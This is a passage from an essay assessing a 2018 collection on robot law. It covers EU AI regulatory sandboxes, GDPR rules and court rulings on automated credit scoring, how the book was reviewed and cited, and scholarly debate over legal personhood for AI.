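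The evidence for this half of the chapter is weaker still. It consists mainly of examples and counts of accelerators, and the source on Microsoft's programme is an interview with its head of communications. None of it shows that startups do better in accelerators than outside them. The two halves also fit together awkwardly, since the authors treat venture capital as the mark of success in their empirical test but doubt in the second half that venture capital is what most regions lack. They answer that investment and a good ecosystem strengthen each other.

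The BIS study suggests that the type of large company matters. In the three years after big banks bought fintech companies, early-stage venture capital in the country was 30% above its long-term average. Purchases by big technology companies had no such effect, possibly because those companies compete directly with the startups. Buying a company is different from running an accelerator, but the chapter's examples of companies that run accelerators include Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft.

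### Sandboxes under the AI Act

The EU has since applied the idea to AI directly. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, when the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline by a year. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller firms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

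These sandboxes offer less freedom than the British one. Under Article 57 of the Act, the authority guides a firm on how to comply and may not fine it for breaking the Act if the firm keeps to the agreed plan and follows the guidance in good faith. The firm remains liable for damage to third parties, so a walker injured by a mushroom-picking robot being tested could still claim compensation.

The Commission published draft common rules for the sandboxes in December 2025 but had not adopted them by April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The paper warns that some national authorities may have fewer resources than others and that AI companies may seek out the least demanding sandbox. Ahern (2025) raises the same concern in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* and wants the Commission to act decisively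 on common rules.

Fenwick and colleagues saw competition between jurisdictions as a point in favour of sandboxes, because a sandbox could give a place a "competitive edge" as a regional centre for AI. In a single market, however, one country's lenient sandbox can cause problems for the others, since a product that goes through it may be sold in all of them.

On 4 December 2026, the Council announced that member states had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation calls for countries to set conditions for taking part, which could cover liability and how a product reaches the market after the trial, and to have procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, written about the Commission's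 proposal in October, Divissenko (2026) thought the proposal looked modest and non-binding but could simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation also covers how to collect and analyse results. If countries follow that part, researchers may eventually be able to make for AI the comparison that Fenwick and colleagues attempted for fintech.

### Old rules for new data processors

A sandbox helps a regulator that does not yet know which rule it wants. The EU already had a rule for personal data, the GDPR, and the book's other two chapters on regulation are about how well it works for AI.

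Wrigley (2018), in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, rejects a separate regime for bots, much as Revolidis and Dahi reject one for robots. According to the abstract, bots can gather and combine information with unprecedented ability and patience, but their processing is often substantially similar to a human's. A law that applied only because a bot was involved would then treat similar cases differently.

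Wrigley finds three regulatory approaches within the GDPR. Under the general approach, the same rules apply to all processing. The specific approach adds rules for automated processing. Under co-regulation, the organisations that control the data have to analyse and reduce the risks themselves. All three would apply to a bank that uses a bot to screen loan applications. The bank needs a lawful basis for using applicants' data, just as it would if a clerk read the forms. It faces extra restrictions if the bot alone refuses a loan. It may also have to assess the system's risks before switching it on.

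Co-regulation gives the law some of the flexibility that Fenwick and colleagues want, and it doesn't suspend any rules, but it relies on the bank to judge its own system honestly. Bots might also help the people whose data the bank holds. In a note to *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Wrigley discusses a bot that could withdraw a person's consent, and says it would need security measures to verify who was asking.

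Hänold (2018), in *Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, focuses on the specific rules and is more critical of them. In her abstract, she warns that algorithms can discriminate, and that they treat people as members of whatever group they assign them to. The main safeguard is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

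Two difficulties appear in Hänold's notes. The first is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The European Parliament had proposed the broader word "predominantly". Under the final text, a company might escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The second difficulty is secrecy. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had refused to disclose the comparison groups and weights behind its scores. Official guidance that Hänold quotes also held that the right of access covers the expected consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". Legal scholars disagreed about this. One article she cites denies that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and another argues for a right to "legibility".

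### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled on both difficulties, in cases about credit scores. The first case, decided in December 2023, involved SCHUFA itself. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation of her score, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have to tell her.

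The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. The German court that had referred the case seriously doubted whether the national provision on scoring, one of the rules Hänold examines, was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court. The ruling narrows the gap left by the word "solely", but a lender that gives the score only modest weight may still fall outside Article 22.

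In the second judgment, from February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the credit result. Telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not, because she could not be expected to understand it.

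A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court reached these results by interpreting the existing GDPR, as Wrigley's approach would suggest, and it gave people more than the 2018 guidance had allowed. The customer can now find out what counted against her, but the explanation does not stop a credit agency from judging her by how other people of her age and postcode have paid their bills, which Hänold objects to.

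## Who has cited the book, and for what?

The Court of Justice's rulings on credit scores partly addressed Hänold's concerns, but they don't show that the court had read Hänold. Reviews and citations are better evidence of who used the book. They need careful reading, because a citation can be anything from a long rebuttal to a name in a footnote.

### A librarian's recommendation

Sara Bensley, a legal technology specialist at the University of Florida's law library, reviewed the $159.99 book for the *Law Library Journal*. Her review takes up about a page of *Keeping Up with New Legal Titles*, a column that deMaine and Azyndar (2020) compiled to help law librarians decide what to buy.

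Bensley recommended the book for academic collections, "especially those with a European law and/or robotics focus". She thought it would probably be useful to scholars interested in the philosophical side of technology law and to people researching privacy regulation. She noted that the authors mostly avoid technical jargon and do not expect readers to know the technology.

Her main reservation is that the book is "not a thorough exposition of the topic" but a series of "deep dives" into parts of it. Springer's page for the book quotes the next two sentences of the review but omits this one. The omission is minor, since nobody expects nine chapters to cover all of robot law, but a library looking for a textbook would want to know about the book's limited coverage.

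Bensley also found that every chapter after the introduction stands alone because the authors' fields differ so much. A reader who wants to compare van den Hoven van Genderen's view of robots with that of Revolidis and Dahi therefore gets little help from the book. She describes both of those chapters, and Dervanović's on AI lawyers, as largely philosophical and as "raising far more questions than answers". She seems to mean this as praise, since she also calls them thought-provoking. Springer advertises the book as covering "diverse jurisdictions", but Bensley thought its focus was clearly European.

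The reviewer does not assess whether the book's arguments are right. For example, she reports that Fenwick and colleagues consider the British regulatory sandbox a notable success, but does not ask what evidence they had. Her review is a reason to acquire the book, but it is not evidence for any particular chapter's conclusions.

### Accesses and citations

In April 2024, Springer's page showed about 45,000 accesses and 84 citations for the whole book, and a figure of 17 from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in places such as news stories, social media and policy documents. In September 2025, the University of Copenhagen's research portal showed four citations for the chapter by Fenwick and colleagues, using data from Elsevier's Scopus database. In December 2025, the citations field was blank in the record for Corrales and colleagues at EconPapers, an index of economics research.

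These figures are compatible, since Springer's covers nine chapters and Copenhagen's covers one. More importantly, a database can count only the citations in works it has indexed. Scopus selects the journals and books it covers, so it may miss a citation in a master's thesis, a court judgment or a parliamentary report. EconPapers specialises in economics, and its blank field probably means it has no data, not that nobody has cited the book.

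Databases also have to match each reference to the right publication, which is difficult because the records for this book are inconsistent. EconPapers lists the author of the personhood chapter as "Robert Hoven van Genderen", omitting "van den". Copenhagen's portal lists the chapter on dynamic regulation as 33 pages long, but Springer gives its page range as 81 to 103, which is 23 pages. The heading of Bensley's review gives the publisher as "Singer" instead of Springer. Databases may also differ on whether an article that cites two chapters counts once or twice.

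The number of accesses is even harder to interpret. There are more than 500 for every citation, but an access shows only that somebody opened something. A student who opens three chapters looking for a definition, and reads none of them, may add three to the total, whereas if an official drafting the 2024 product liability directive had studied one chapter closely, that might have added only one. The total doesn't show that the book changed anyone's mind, but it does show that people came across it, which is worth knowing about an expensive academic collection.

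### Kurki's footnote

Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher, cites the personhood chapter in *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, which Oxford University Press published in 2019. The book is now open access, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Visa AJ Kurki*. The citation comes in its sixth chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*. (An animal law conference put a copy of the chapter online in 2023, but the text dates from 2019.)

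Kurki asks separately whether an AI could matter for its own sake, as a child does, whether it could be legally responsible for its actions, and whether it could take part in commerce. On responsibility, he observes that an AI could be liable in tort only if it could own property. In a footnote to that sentence, he refers readers to Gabriel Hallevy's *When Robots Kill* (2013), a book on criminal law, and to van den Hoven van Genderen's chapter.

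In the footnote, Kurki lists the chapter as background and gives no page number. He does not describe, adopt or dispute its argument. He had little reason to take sides, because he says he wants to structure the debate over AI personhood, not join it.

The two authors' views of legal personhood nevertheless overlap. Van den Hoven van Genderen thinks it can come in degrees, and Kurki thinks it is a bundle of separate elements, such as owning property, making contracts and being answerable for wrongdoing. Kurki contrasts this with what he calls the Orthodox View, that anything that holds rights or duties is a legal person.

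Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act to show what is wrong with the Orthodox View. The Act bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. If the robots matter for their own sake, the Act gives them rights, so they would be legal persons under the Orthodox View. Kurki doubts this, because animals have similar rights today, and slaves once had them, without being legal persons. He thinks the robots would probably be legal persons if nobody could own them and the law protected them much more widely, for instance by treating an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

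Kurki cites Pagallo's article on Vital and Sophia as one example of writing that describes personhood in the orthodox way. Pagallo is the first author of the 2018 collection's introduction, but this article is not in the collection. Kurki cites it more critically than he cites van den Hoven van Genderen's chapter in the collection. A citation count for the book would include only the citation of that chapter.

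Kurki also gives deterrence as a reason for holding an AI responsible, separate from compensating a victim. Suppose an AI trades shares, owns its own money and aims only to get richer. It could make €100,000 by insider trading, with a one in four chance of a €500,000 fine. Even if it kept the profit either way, it would lose €25,000 on average, so the risk of a fine would stop it from making a trade it would otherwise make.

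Kurki sees several problems with what he calls the "angelic ideal", the view that programmers should build AIs that always obey the law. A programmer might refuse, and an AI might misunderstand what the law requires. Breaking a legal duty can also leave everyone better off. In his example, a family of twelve wants to book the whole of a small hotel, but a family of four has already reserved one of its three suites. The owner cannot reach the smaller family, so he moves them to a hotel across the road at a 30% discount. He has broken a contract, but both families and both hotels gain, so the designer of an AI hotel manager might want it to do the same.

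An AI with no property could not pay a fine, but Kurki thinks the threat of being disabled might work instead. The threat could work even on an AI with no instinct for self-preservation, as long as the AI recognised that it could not achieve its goals once switched off.

This argument is narrower than the debate about robot accidents, because Kurki assumes a "strong" AI that can act like a human in the relevant respects, including taking the law into account. The mushroom-picking robot cannot take penalties into account, so they would not deter it. Switching it off would not pay the injured walker's medical bills either. Deterrence is a reason to punish some future AI systems, but it doesn't support using electronic personality to compensate people.

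### Similar ideas in later work

Legal scholars have continued to write about robot personhood since the EU decided to treat robots as products. Some of their ideas resemble those in the 2018 collection, but that does not show that they had read it.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says there is little question that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and suggests that other states would then probably recognise it. Its examples of non-human legal persons include temples in India and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. Kurki rejects personhood for idols and rivers, so scholars still disagree about what a legislature can achieve by declaring something a person. The article also notes that a few writers would try robots as criminals and punish them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destroying them.

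In the abstract of *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor attribute the course of the debate partly to technical progress and partly to the theories of personhood that lawyers already hold. They divide these theories into "singularist" and "clustered" ones. Kurki's bundle theory is a clustered one, and van den Hoven van Genderen's grades of legal status seem closer to the clustered theories than to the idea of a single, indivisible status.

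The closest parallel is with Pagallo. Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, proposes a category called "legal agentivity" for the most advanced robots. They would remain products, but the law would recognise their ability to act in legal transactions. Pizzetti reserves personhood for human beings because he thinks machines cannot share their equal dignity. He draws this middle category partly from medicine, where the law protects embryos and dead bodies without giving them all the rights of a living person.

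This is very similar to Pagallo's legal agenthood, and both men use the example of the Roman slave. But Pagallo set out that idea in articles outside the collection, so if Pizzetti drew on Pagallo, he drew on those articles. Both could also have taken the example directly from Roman law. Pizzetti does cite Kurki's book for the history of the legal concept of a person, but that doesn't show that he used the chapter cited in Kurki's footnote.

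### Which text, and whose opinion?

Anyone who cites the chapter on dynamic regulation has to choose between the version in the book and one posted on a free preprint server in July 2024. The preprint's reference list includes works from 2019, so it is not identical to the 2018 text. The abstracts match almost word for word, except that "this chapter" has become "this article".

Readers who see "2024" might assume that the authors had the AI Act and recent chatbots in mind, but the figures on fintech investment end in 2016. Quotations and page references should come from the 2018 version or be marked as coming from the later one. Having two versions is also another reason databases could split the citations between separate records.

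Citations also need care to credit chapter authors rather than the editors. Short references to the book begin with Corrales Compagnucci's name because he is the first editor, which makes it easy to credit him by mistake. For example, "Corrales and colleagues argue that robots need legal personhood" would be wrong, because van den Hoven van Genderen wrote the chapter on that question. Revolidis and Dahi take a different position in the next chapter, so the book has no single view to attribute to its editors.

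Even the two chapters that Corrales Compagnucci did co-write can cause confusion, because Springer and Copenhagen's portal list the names in different orders. Springer credits the chapter on dynamic regulation to Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales, in that order. The portal puts Corrales Compagnucci first, although it marks Fenwick as the corresponding author. For the introduction, Springer lists Pagallo first, while the portal lists Pagallo after Corrales Compagnucci.

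Kurki's short footnote correctly names van den Hoven van Genderen and the title of his chapter before the three editors and the book. The recommended citation in Indiana University's repository lists the whole review column under deMaine and Azyndar, who compiled it, so anyone who uses that citation will credit Bensley's opinion of the book to them.
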